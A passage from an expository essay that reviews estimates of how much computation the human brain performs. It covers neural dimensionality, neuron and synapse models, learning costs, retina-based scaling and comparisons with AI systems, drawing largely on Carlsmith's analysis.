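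Dahmen and colleagues attribute the low relative dimensionality to strong recurrent connections, through which neurons in a network influence one another. In their theory, D/N = (1 − R²)², where R measures the strength of this feedback and the network becomes unstable at R = 1. They estimated that R was above 0.8 in 93% of the activity states they identified, which implies a dimensionality below 13% of the number of neurons. Dimensionality also differed by about half or more between states in the same session, so a cortical area does not have one fixed dimensionality.

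Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) also found high dimensionality in the responses of mice to pictures. For *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, they recorded about 10,000 neurons at once while the mice looked at nearly 3,000 images (Simons Foundation, *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest*, 2019). The variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n, so the second component had half the variance of the first and the hundredth had one hundredth, with no point at which the rest became negligible. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar decline in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons.

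In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged one million neurons across the mouse cortex. The dimensionality of the activity kept rising as they included more neurons, and they found no upper limit. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The rest was spread over a growing number of patterns that extended across the cortex and had no immediate connection to what the mouse was doing. Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory did the work, suggested in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier researchers may have underestimated dimensionality because they could not record enough neurons.

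Dahmen's plateau and Manley's continued growth may be compatible, because the two groups used different measures. Dahmen and colleagues point out that the participation ratio weights each pattern by its variance, while Manley and colleagues counted statistically significant patterns without this weighting. If variance declines as 1/n, 2,800 components would have a participation ratio of only 44, but it would take about 1,200 of them to account for 90% of the variance, and the first ten would account for about a third. With a million components, the participation ratio would still be only 126. Which number better represents effective capacity depends on whether the weak patterns contribute to computation, which can't be determined from their variance alone.

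### How simple tasks and curved manifolds affect the count

An animal doing something simple may not need many patterns of neural activity. Suppose a monkey reaches towards one of eight targets, and a researcher averages the activity at a given moment over many reaches to each target. This gives eight points, which span at most seven dimensions even if the researcher records a million neurons. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that typical laboratory tasks are so narrow that low dimensionality was likely from the start. He notes that motor cortex activity has more dimensions when animals make a broad range of movements than when they only reach from point to point.

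Other results fit this explanation. *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* reports that neural activity had about three dimensions in one part of the rat hippocampal region and five in another while the rats ran through a T-shaped maze. Artificial networks trained on simple tasks need only two or three, according to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*. This seems to be because the tasks required the networks to represent only one important variable, the angle of their response.

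Stimuli can also restrict activity that would otherwise vary more freely. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera recorded from the sensory cortex of alert rats for *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (2016). They found that dimensionality rose with the number of neurons, and rose faster between trials than during a stimulus. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* studied one class of simple networks theoretically and found that low-dimensional activity arose systematically only when the inputs were also low-dimensional. A person in an ordinary day receives far more varied inputs than a rat in a maze, so ten dimensions is probably a poor guide to what a human cortical network can do.

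Dimensionality can also be misleadingly high. If 100 neurons each fire only while a rat is in a different hundredth of a track, and the rat spends equal time in every part, the participation ratio is 99, even though the neurons represent only one variable, the rat's position. The activity follows a one-dimensional path that bends through 99 dimensions. Perich distinguishes the path's embedding dimensionality, the number of dimensions it extends through, from its intrinsic dimensionality, the number needed to describe a position along it. His real example is grid cells, neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that help it navigate. Their activity mostly occupied about six dimensions, but it lay on a two-dimensional surface within them, shaped like a doughnut.

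Such curvature may be common. De and Chaudhuri (2023) note in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* that the brain typically uses many more neurons to represent a variable than the variable has dimensions. Principal component analysis can only find flat subspaces, so it may count many dimensions where there are few variables. The extra neurons aren't necessarily redundant. If the cells were noiseless, the 100 neurons encoding position on the track could distinguish 100 positions, while two such neurons could distinguish only two.

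### Separating signal from noise

Independent noise adds a dimension for every neuron recorded, so if dimensionality keeps rising as more neurons are recorded, the rise may partly reflect noise. Researchers usually correct for this by showing an animal the same stimulus more than once. They look for patterns in one set of responses, measure how much of the patterns' variance recurs in another set, and treat the rest as noise.

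Weak patterns are difficult to measure, particularly when an experiment has more neurons than trials, because chance similarities between neurons can look like real structure. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* developed new statistical methods for this problem. It found that the variance in mouse visual cortex does not follow a single 1/n decline, and that the later components fall off faster than Stringer and colleagues reported. If this is right, the visual cortex has fewer usable dimensions than the 2019 result suggested.

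Repeating a stimulus to filter out noise also removes too much. If a mouse is hungry during one showing and frightened during the next, part of the difference in its responses may represent its internal state. A researcher interested only in vision would discard this difference as noise, but the mouse may need the information. Manley and colleagues interpret the higher dimensions they found as internal variables that may relate to cognition. Patterns that extend across the cortex are unlikely to be independent noise in single cells, but the mouse doesn't necessarily use them.

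A few hundred dimensions in a network of 10,000 neurons would, at face value, reduce its effective size by a factor of between ten and a hundred. This reduction is much larger than the evidence supports for silent and unreliable synapses. It is also much less certain, because it comes from mice that had little to look at and uses a measure that gives little weight to weak patterns. The measure also describes the activity a network produces, which may be simpler than the work needed to produce it. Dahmen and colleagues note that extra dimensions can help a network tell signals apart, while fewer can help it generalise to new ones. A circuit may therefore do useful work by compressing a rich input into a few dimensions.

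### People who lack large parts of the brain

If much of the brain duplicated the rest, people should be able to lose a good deal of it and still think well, and some do. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherectomy, removing or disconnecting one half of the cerebrum. Carlsmith cites a 2004 study of 71 such patients by Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues. IQ scores changed by less than 15 points between surgery and follow-up in 34 of the 53 patients whose scores could be compared.

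The study compares the patients' scores after the operation with their own scores before it, when they already had severe seizures, rather than with the scores of healthy people. A small change may therefore mean that the diseased half was already contributing little before the operation. The other 19 patients changed by 15 points or more, at least one standard deviation on the usual IQ scale.

A very small number of people have no cerebellum, which normally contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. According to some reports, their intelligence is only mildly affected, if at all, but other researchers dispute claims that some of them have no symptoms. Many have trouble controlling their movements, and cognitive impairment can be severe.

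Carlsmith doubts that these cases justify an 80% discount. The cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. Its granule cells have so few synapses that it may also have only a small share of the brain's total. Leaving it out might therefore change an estimate based on synaptic events very little. Leaving out half of the cerebrum would reduce the total by at most about half, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

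Carlsmith's main reply is that an estimate for the whole brain has to cover everything the brain can do. Someone without a cerebellum may hold a conversation but be unable to perform surgery or calligraphy. An IQ test covers only a small part of what people do, so a stable score doesn't show that the missing tissue had no use. He also finds it hard to believe that large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy but do nothing would have survived evolution. He does accept that cases of missing brain tissue support the narrower claim that some tasks don't need the whole brain. These may include tasks that interest AI developers, such as language processing and scientific reasoning.

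### Behaviour at ten bits per second

Human behaviour provides a different argument for a small effective capacity. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. Their simplest example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. At that rate, Meister told The Transmitter, the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

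They found similar rates in activities that involve little movement. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or 12 per second. The fastest person to memorise a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits per second. Some of their other figures are higher, at 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, so 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

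Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in roughly 10^8 times as much information as the 10 or so bits per second that a person's behaviour expresses. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister also calculate that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, assuming 2 bits per spike and a few spikes per second. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, it would take about 30 neurons to match the person, but the whole cortex would still transmit about 6 billion bits per second, roughly 600 million times the person's rate.

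Zheng and Meister treat the gap as an unsolved problem rather than concluding that almost all of this activity is redundant. They say there are plausible reasons for the large number of neurons that handle sensation and movement, but not for the large number that handle the few bits needed to control behaviour.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate is designed to count only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses, and to ignore others, such as how hard they press it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister answer one objection about unconscious processing, that the brain might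 absorb vast amounts of visual detail without awareness. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes needed to learn only about two bits to adapt. But this calculation concerns what the visual system learns over time, not the continuous control of muscles during walking.

Even if 10 bits per second were exactly right for all behaviour, it would not limit the computation that goes into choosing those bits. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits by making one, whether the choice took a second or an hour. Carlsmith gives the more extreme example of factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits. Finding its two prime factors, which together fit in 800 bits, took about 900 years of computing time on a single processor core running at 2.1 billion cycles per second, or about 6 × 10^19 cycles.

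Carlsmith acknowledges that brains don't appear to be factoring large numbers, and these examples don't show that brains do anywhere near that much computation internally. He thinks that limits on the information entering and leaving a neuron may still provide a good argument that the processing inside it is simple. To make that argument, someone would have to show how much computation it takes to turn, say, 10,000 to 100,000 bits of input per second into 10 bits of output, and the bit rates alone don't determine this.

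## How much computation neural activity is worth

Spike counts don't measure how much computation happens inside a neuron. Suppose the brain has 10^14 synaptic events per second. If a computer can reproduce the effect of each event with one addition, it needs 10^14 FLOP/s. If each event sets off a process that takes 1,000 operations to reproduce, the computer needs 10^17 FLOP/s. In this section, effective capacity means useful work, measured by the arithmetic a computer would need to do the same job.

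Researchers can estimate how much computation neural activity is worth by adding up the computation needed to model the brain's synapses and neurons in enough detail. They can also find an artificial system that does the same job as a piece of the brain, measure how much arithmetic it uses, and scale that up to the whole brain.

### One to a hundred operations per event

A neuron contains intricate chemistry, but it can affect behaviour only through the signals it sends to other cells. Carlsmith therefore assumes that a model that sends the same signals in response to the same inputs does the neuron's job, even if it leaves out most of the chemistry.

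The simplest model of this kind needs one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer doesn't have to multiply the weight by anything first. Artificial neural networks use two FLOP per connection because their units have graded activity, which the computer multiplies by the weight before adding. But graded activity roughly corresponds to a firing rate, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so the comparison suggests fewer than two FLOP per spike.

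The addition doesn't have to be precise either. Published estimates put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits and that of a synapse's strength at a few bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, while a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

In real synapses, channels in the receiving neuron open and close over several milliseconds, so the voltage rises and falls gradually, and the timing can determine whether two inputs together trigger a spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per event to reproduce a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for error. He doubts that unreliable release adds much, because a computer can draw a random number from a simple distribution with little computation, and many network models leave the randomness out. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him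 that the brain might control this randomness in more complex ways.

If synapses handle 10^13 to 10^15 events per second and each event takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total for the synapses is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The estimate of 1 FLOP per event follows from a specific model of what a synapse does. The estimate of 100 is mostly a safety margin, and no measurement shows that it is enough.

AI Impacts got a higher value by comparing the brain with supercomputers. One test measures how many links in a large network a supercomputer can follow per second. Eight machines achieved about 1.7 billion links per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or nearly 600 FLOP per link. If the brain had the same ratio, its 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 events per second would correspond to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in supercomputers. AI Impacts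 has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar, and a brain that uses most of its energy for communication could easily have a much lower one.

### Counting events or counting milliseconds

These estimates use event-based counting, which counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation can instead update every synapse once per millisecond. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. This is 1,000 to 10,000 times more than event-based counting gives, because a typical synapse receives a spike only once every 1,000 to 10,000 milliseconds. The choice of counting method changes the estimate far more than any correction for silent or unreliable synapses.

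Nearly all of the extra operations add zero. Much AI hardware performs such operations, and the chip maker Cerebras has estimated that they make up 50 to 98% of the multiplications in deep learning. Carlsmith treats them as an engineering problem rather than a requirement of the task. Some brain simulations already avoid them, including one from 2009 that updated its neurons every millisecond but its synapses only when a spike arrived.

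Event-based counting can also work for synapses that change between spikes. Many, for instance, weaken briefly after use and then recover. If the weakening fades exponentially with a time constant τ, the fraction left after a time t is e^(−t/τ), so a program can calculate it when the next spike arrives instead of updating it every millisecond. With a time constant of 200 milliseconds and a gap of one second, less than 1% of the weakening remains.

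Electrical synapses are a better objection. These channels join two neurons directly and let current flow between them all the time, so a simulation has to update them at every step. They would require more computation in total than chemical synapses unless they were about 1,000 times rarer. Neuroscientists think they are much less common, but it isn't clear that the difference is that large.

More detailed brain simulations require far more computation. AI Impacts lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a whole brain: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10^22 for one that includes the neurons' electrical properties in detail, and 10^25 for one that also includes their metabolism. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation considered these three levels of detail the most plausible. However, they were discussing how to copy a brain's activity,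 and a computer might do the same work without copying it so closely. The participants were also probably not typical neuroscientists.

### The cost of working out when neurons fire

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a synapse needs an update only when a spike arrives, perhaps once per second or less. Each neuron may need 1,000 updates per second. When activity is sparse, the neurons can therefore need about as many updates in total as the synapses.

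A neuron with 1,000 incoming synapses that each receive one spike per second gets an average of one spike per millisecond, and adding the synapse's weight takes one FLOP. Updating even a simple model of the neuron takes about 13 FLOP in the same millisecond, or more than 90% of the total. If the synapses received spikes only a tenth as often, the update's share would be over 99%.

The cost depends heavily on the model. The simplest, borrowed from artificial neural networks, is a rectified linear unit, which passes on the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the currents through different types of ion channel. Carlsmith gives these costs for a brain of 10^11 neurons:

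| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

A computer might not need to update every neuron at every time step. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its output spikes at once. Sarpeshkar seems to have counted 1,200 FLOP, enough for one millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, only when a neuron fires. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the whole brain would then need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 10^17. Updating a neuron whenever an input arrives would reduce the computation much less, because at the same firing rates a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives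 between 100 and 10,000 inputs per second.

Neuroscientists don't agree on which model is good enough. In laboratory tests, simple models have predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which bypassed any processing in the dendrites.

In crustaceans, a circuit of about 30 neurons controls muscles in the stomach. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce similar rhythms, so producing the rhythm doesn't seem to require copying one animal's exact values. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out to Carlsmith that its biological details also help it move smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

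Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, so he uses the computation it requires as his upper estimate for working out when neurons fire. The main reason he might be wrong is that the version in the table leaves out dendrites.

### How complex a single neuron is

The models in the table treat a neuron as a single point where all its inputs add up. In real neurons, inputs can also interact within a dendrite before they reach the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes how in 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed a two-layer network to predict the firing rate of a simulated pyramidal neuron. The hidden units stood for dendrites and the output unit for the cell body. According to Carlsmith, their network explained 94% of the variance in the neuron's response, compared with 82% for a one-layer network.

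Human neurons may have more of these semi-independent parts than rodent neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports simulations of NMDA spikes, which are voltage surges within a dendrite that depend on NMDA receptors. In the simulations, a human neuron in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex could produce about 25 of these spikes independently at the same time, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute this operation, called exclusive or (XOR).

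That makes the point neuron a poor description of these cells, but it doesn't mean that imitating them takes much computation. Three simple artificial units can compute XOR. If a computer updated 25 dendritic parts in every neuron each millisecond, at 11 FLOP per part, it would need about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain's 10^11 neurons, which is below Carlsmith's upper estimate.

The figure of 11 FLOP comes from an argument that Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Suppose a point neuron sums 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then applies a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If instead each of ten dendrites sums 100 of the inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120, because each dendrite adds only 11 FLOP. Since dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more parts that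 apply their own function than it has inputs, so the total can rise only about tenfold.

The argument is weaker under event-based counting. It depends on the computer adding all 1,000 inputs at every step, which makes the computation for a few extra functions look small. If only one spike arrives per millisecond, the synapses require one FLOP, and updating 100 dendritic parts requires about 1,000.

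Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, provided the best-known evidence for a much higher estimate. They fed random spikes into a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cortical pyramidal neuron with 1,278 inputs. They then trained artificial networks to predict the simulated neuron's voltage and its spikes to the nearest millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to get a good fit. When they removed the voltage-dependent NMDA currents from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. These currents make one input's effect depend on which others are active.

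Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, simulating 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times as much as the Hodgkin–Huxley model would need.

He gives several reasons for caution. The researchers described their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might do as well. They also predicted voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. More fundamentally, a system can be hard to predict without being able to do much useful computation. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits.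 Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, showed that much smaller models can imitate the same simulated neuron. They suspected that the deep network was so large because its design suited the problem badly. It had no memory of its own and had to work out the neuron's state from a long stretch of past inputs at every step. Their expressive leaky memory (ELM) neuron instead has a set of memory units, each of which gradually forgets what it stores. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) gives this rule for updating one unit in a recent version:

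new memory = λ × old memory + (1 − λ) × proposed value, where λ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time between updates and τ is how long the unit takes to forget. With a τ of 25 milliseconds and an update every millisecond, λ is 0.96, so the unit keeps 96% of its old value at each step. A small neural network calculates the proposed value from the current inputs and all the old memories.

Spieler and colleagues tested their models on the same data, and to the same standard of accuracy, as Beniaguev and colleagues. The deep network had needed about 10 million adjustable parameters, while an ELM neuron needed about 53,000. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a stretch of dendrite might, needed only 8,000. A good fit still took 10 to 20 memory units, and accuracy fell sharply without the hidden layer that let inputs interact, so the simulated neuron was far from a simple point.

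An ELM neuron uses nearly all of its parameters once per step, in one multiplication and one addition, so the 8,000-parameter version would need about 16,000 FLOP per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, that is roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or a thousandth of what the deep network would need. Even this estimate treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, though most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. Modeling only the cortex, which has about 16 billion neurons by a newer count than Lennie's, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

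Dendrites could therefore push the total above Carlsmith's upper estimate, but probably by a factor of a few rather than 20,000. This depends on how accurately the original simulation reproduced a real neuron. Nobody has been able to fit a model of this kind to a living cell, because all of a neuron's inputs and outputs can't yet be recorded at once.

*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) tests what complex neurons contribute to a network by separately varying the number of ELM neurons, the complexity of each neuron and the number of connections. Increasing any one of them improved performance. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the best networks balanced the number of neurons against their complexity. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* reports that the benefit of matching a network's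 wiring to the structure of its sensory input depends on how complex its neurons are.

These artificial networks suggest that a network can use fewer neurons if each one is more complex, so two brains with the same number of synaptic events could differ in how much useful computation they do. The networks don't show how complex real neurons are.

### Learning and slow chemical signals

The estimates so far treat synaptic weights as fixed. A computer that learned as the brain does would also have to change them. In the simplest Hebbian rule, it multiplies the activity of the sending neuron by that of the receiving neuron and by a learning rate, then adds the result to the weight. That takes three FLOP, and more elaborate versions take about five. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, takes about as much computation as running the network a second time, because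 the computer passes error signals back through the same connections.

Other theories would require more computation. In a model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, which helps a network learn new things without losing old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a simple model. Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses.

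Many of the changes involved in learning are slow. Over two weeks, adult mice form and lose only 3 to 5% of the spines on their dendrites, so a computer could use many operations on each new spine without adding much to the total. But some forms of learning depend on the timing of spikes to within a few milliseconds, and a slow change in a synapse may result from frequent hidden calculations.

Carlsmith's best guess is that learning, like transmission, takes at most 1 to 100 FLOP per event. Several of the experts he spoke to found this range reasonable. But neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so the range mostly reflects the algorithms people have already thought of. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

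Neuropeptides and other slow chemical signals matter for behaviour, but they probably don't add much computation. A terminal in one well-studied system needs about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, and cells that make the hormone oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds. If every neuron in the brain released a packet every three seconds, and each release took 1,000 FLOP to model, the total would be about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of the range for synapses.

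Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also exchange signals with neurons. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so they would roughly double the computation required if each needed as much as a neuron. They probably need less, because by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith admits that slow processes could still take a lot of computation to model if they involve enough interacting chemicals, but he found no strong evidence that they do.

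### The microchip analogy

All of these estimates assume that synapses and neurons are the right things to count. The same method would greatly overestimate the capacity of a computer chip. Nvidia's V100, the data-centre chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

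Counting each transistor as an operation overstates how much a chip computes, because many transistors have to work together to multiply two numbers, and others only store or move data.

A simulation of an older chip shows a similar gap. Programmers simulated the individual transistors of the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran at about a million cycles per second. On a computer running at roughly a billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at only about 1,000, so each of its cycles took about a million of the computer's. A program that reproduced what the 6502 did without simulating its transistors could run much faster.

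Counting events would remove part of the error for the V100, since not every transistor switches in every cycle. If 1% switched per cycle (an illustrative figure), the estimate would still be 2,000 times too high. If synapses play a similar role to transistors, one FLOP per event could be far too much. The redundancy among noisy neurons makes this plausible.

But nothing shows that a synapse is more like a transistor than like a complete multiplier. Brains are made of slow, unreliable cells, which is a reason to expect some waste. However, efficient mechanisms had hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and some molecular machinery in cells is far more energy-efficient than any supercomputer. The analogy shows that counting parts can enormously overstate a system's capacity, but it doesn't give a correction factor for the brain, since even an engineer calculating one for the V100 would have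 to know what the chip's circuits do.

Carlsmith finds the arguments that his estimates are too high more convincing than the arguments that they are too low. His judgment seems fair for synapses, but less clearly so for learning, because nobody knows what a simplified model of the brain's circuits would have to include.

### Scaling up from the retina

Estimating computation from function avoids having to decide which parts to count, but it requires a piece of the brain whose function is well understood. The usual choice is the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About 100 million light-sensitive cells pass signals through further layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Researchers can control the light that enters the retina and record the spikes that leave it.

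Moravec, whose estimate Bostrom used as his lower figure, treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. He assumed ten detections per second for each fibre of the optic nerve, because people can't tell images apart if they change much faster than that. The retina's total is then

10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

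The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The first step assumes that detecting edges and motion is most of what the retina does. Neuroscientists now know that it also anticipates the path of moving objects, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in brightness and suppresses signals during rapid eye movements. Ten detections per second may be too few, since people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Scaling by weight assumes that a gram of brain does as much computation as a gram of retina.

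Merkle made a similar calculation. He also allowed 100 operations per detection, but assumed 100 detections per second, which gave 10^10 operations per second for the retina. He then scaled by the number of neurons instead of by weight. He took the brain to have 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. His estimate for the retina was ten times Moravec's, but his estimate for the brain was equal or lower.

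Later models predicted the spikes of individual ganglion cells instead of detecting edges. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, while the limit set by the retina's own reliability was about 0.8. In 2017, Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained a recurrent network on recordings from primates, and it explained about 80% of the variance that any model could explain.

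These networks use far more arithmetic than Moravec allowed. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, but most of that work is shared among the cells it predicts. If it predicted 2,500 cells at once, each would cost about 10^7 FLOP/s, and a million would cost 10^13. The primate network needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells it could cover, so he assumed one, which gives 10^14 for the whole retina. He then scaled all three estimates in several ways:

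| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec | From salamander network | From primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Weight or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

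The two networks therefore imply between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Each row assumes that the retina and the rest of the brain do the same amount of computation per neuron, per joule, per gram or per synapse, and at most one of these assumptions can be exactly right. Moravec objected to scaling by neurons because those in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg preferred it because the retina's tissue is structured differently from the brain's. The retina also differs in ways that no row accounts for. It probably learns less, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction, while much of the brain is full of feedback.

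The amount of computation these networks use may reflect their design more than the retina. The salamander estimate depends heavily on how many cells the network's computation is divided among. With ten cells, typical of an experiment, each would account for 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and every figure in that column would be 200 times higher. The researchers were trying to predict spikes accurately, not to minimize computation, and the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues used shows how much computation a later design can save.

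The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 sorts colour images more than 200 pixels on each side into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. At ten images per second, it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network uses on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. The classifier must do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, and much that the retina doesn't do. This makes estimates of 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina look too high, although Moravec's 10^9 is probably too low.

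### Comparing brain regions with AI systems

The same classifier can stand in for part of the visual cortex. Networks trained to recognise objects develop units that respond to edges and curves, as neurons in the visual cortex do. One such network explained about half of the explainable variance in the activity of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex. But the images shown substantially affected only about half of the 307 neurons the researchers recorded, so presumably much of the activity there had some other function.

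To turn this into an estimate, someone has to decide how much of the brain does what the classifier does. In Carlsmith's middle case, classifying images takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's. He also assumes that a classifier as good as a person in every respect would need 100 times as much arithmetic, because current ones do badly on unfamiliar images and can't recognise things like a particular mug. The brain's total is then

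10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

His low and high cases widen the range to 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He admits that he made up the main inputs. He also worries that the fraction may have no true value, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and got lower estimates. He chose AI systems that performed about as well as people on a narrow task, and divided each system's computing rate by the share of the brain he thought the task required. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s. If the same task takes at least 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain is worth at most 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler assigned that task 1% of the brain,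 which implies 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

He concluded that a machine performing 10^15 FLOP/s probably exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. In his comparisons, the machine's capacity is 10 to 1,000 times the brain's, so a few moderate errors in the same direction could eliminate the difference.

A person listening to speech also works out what the speaker means, recognises the voice and notices the mood, so the relevant part of the brain may be doing much more than transcription. If transcription alone took 0.001% of the brain instead of 0.1%, the speech estimate would rise a hundredfold, to 10^14. The method also assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the regions that handle speech. And it counts only the arithmetic needed to run an already trained system, although the corresponding brain regions can keep learning.

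Drexler's approach has an advantage over counting synaptic events because it measures how much arithmetic a task has required on a computer. For the same reason, his estimates can fall as programmers find ways to do each task with less arithmetic, even though the brain stays the same.

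## Converting brain estimates into hardware requirements

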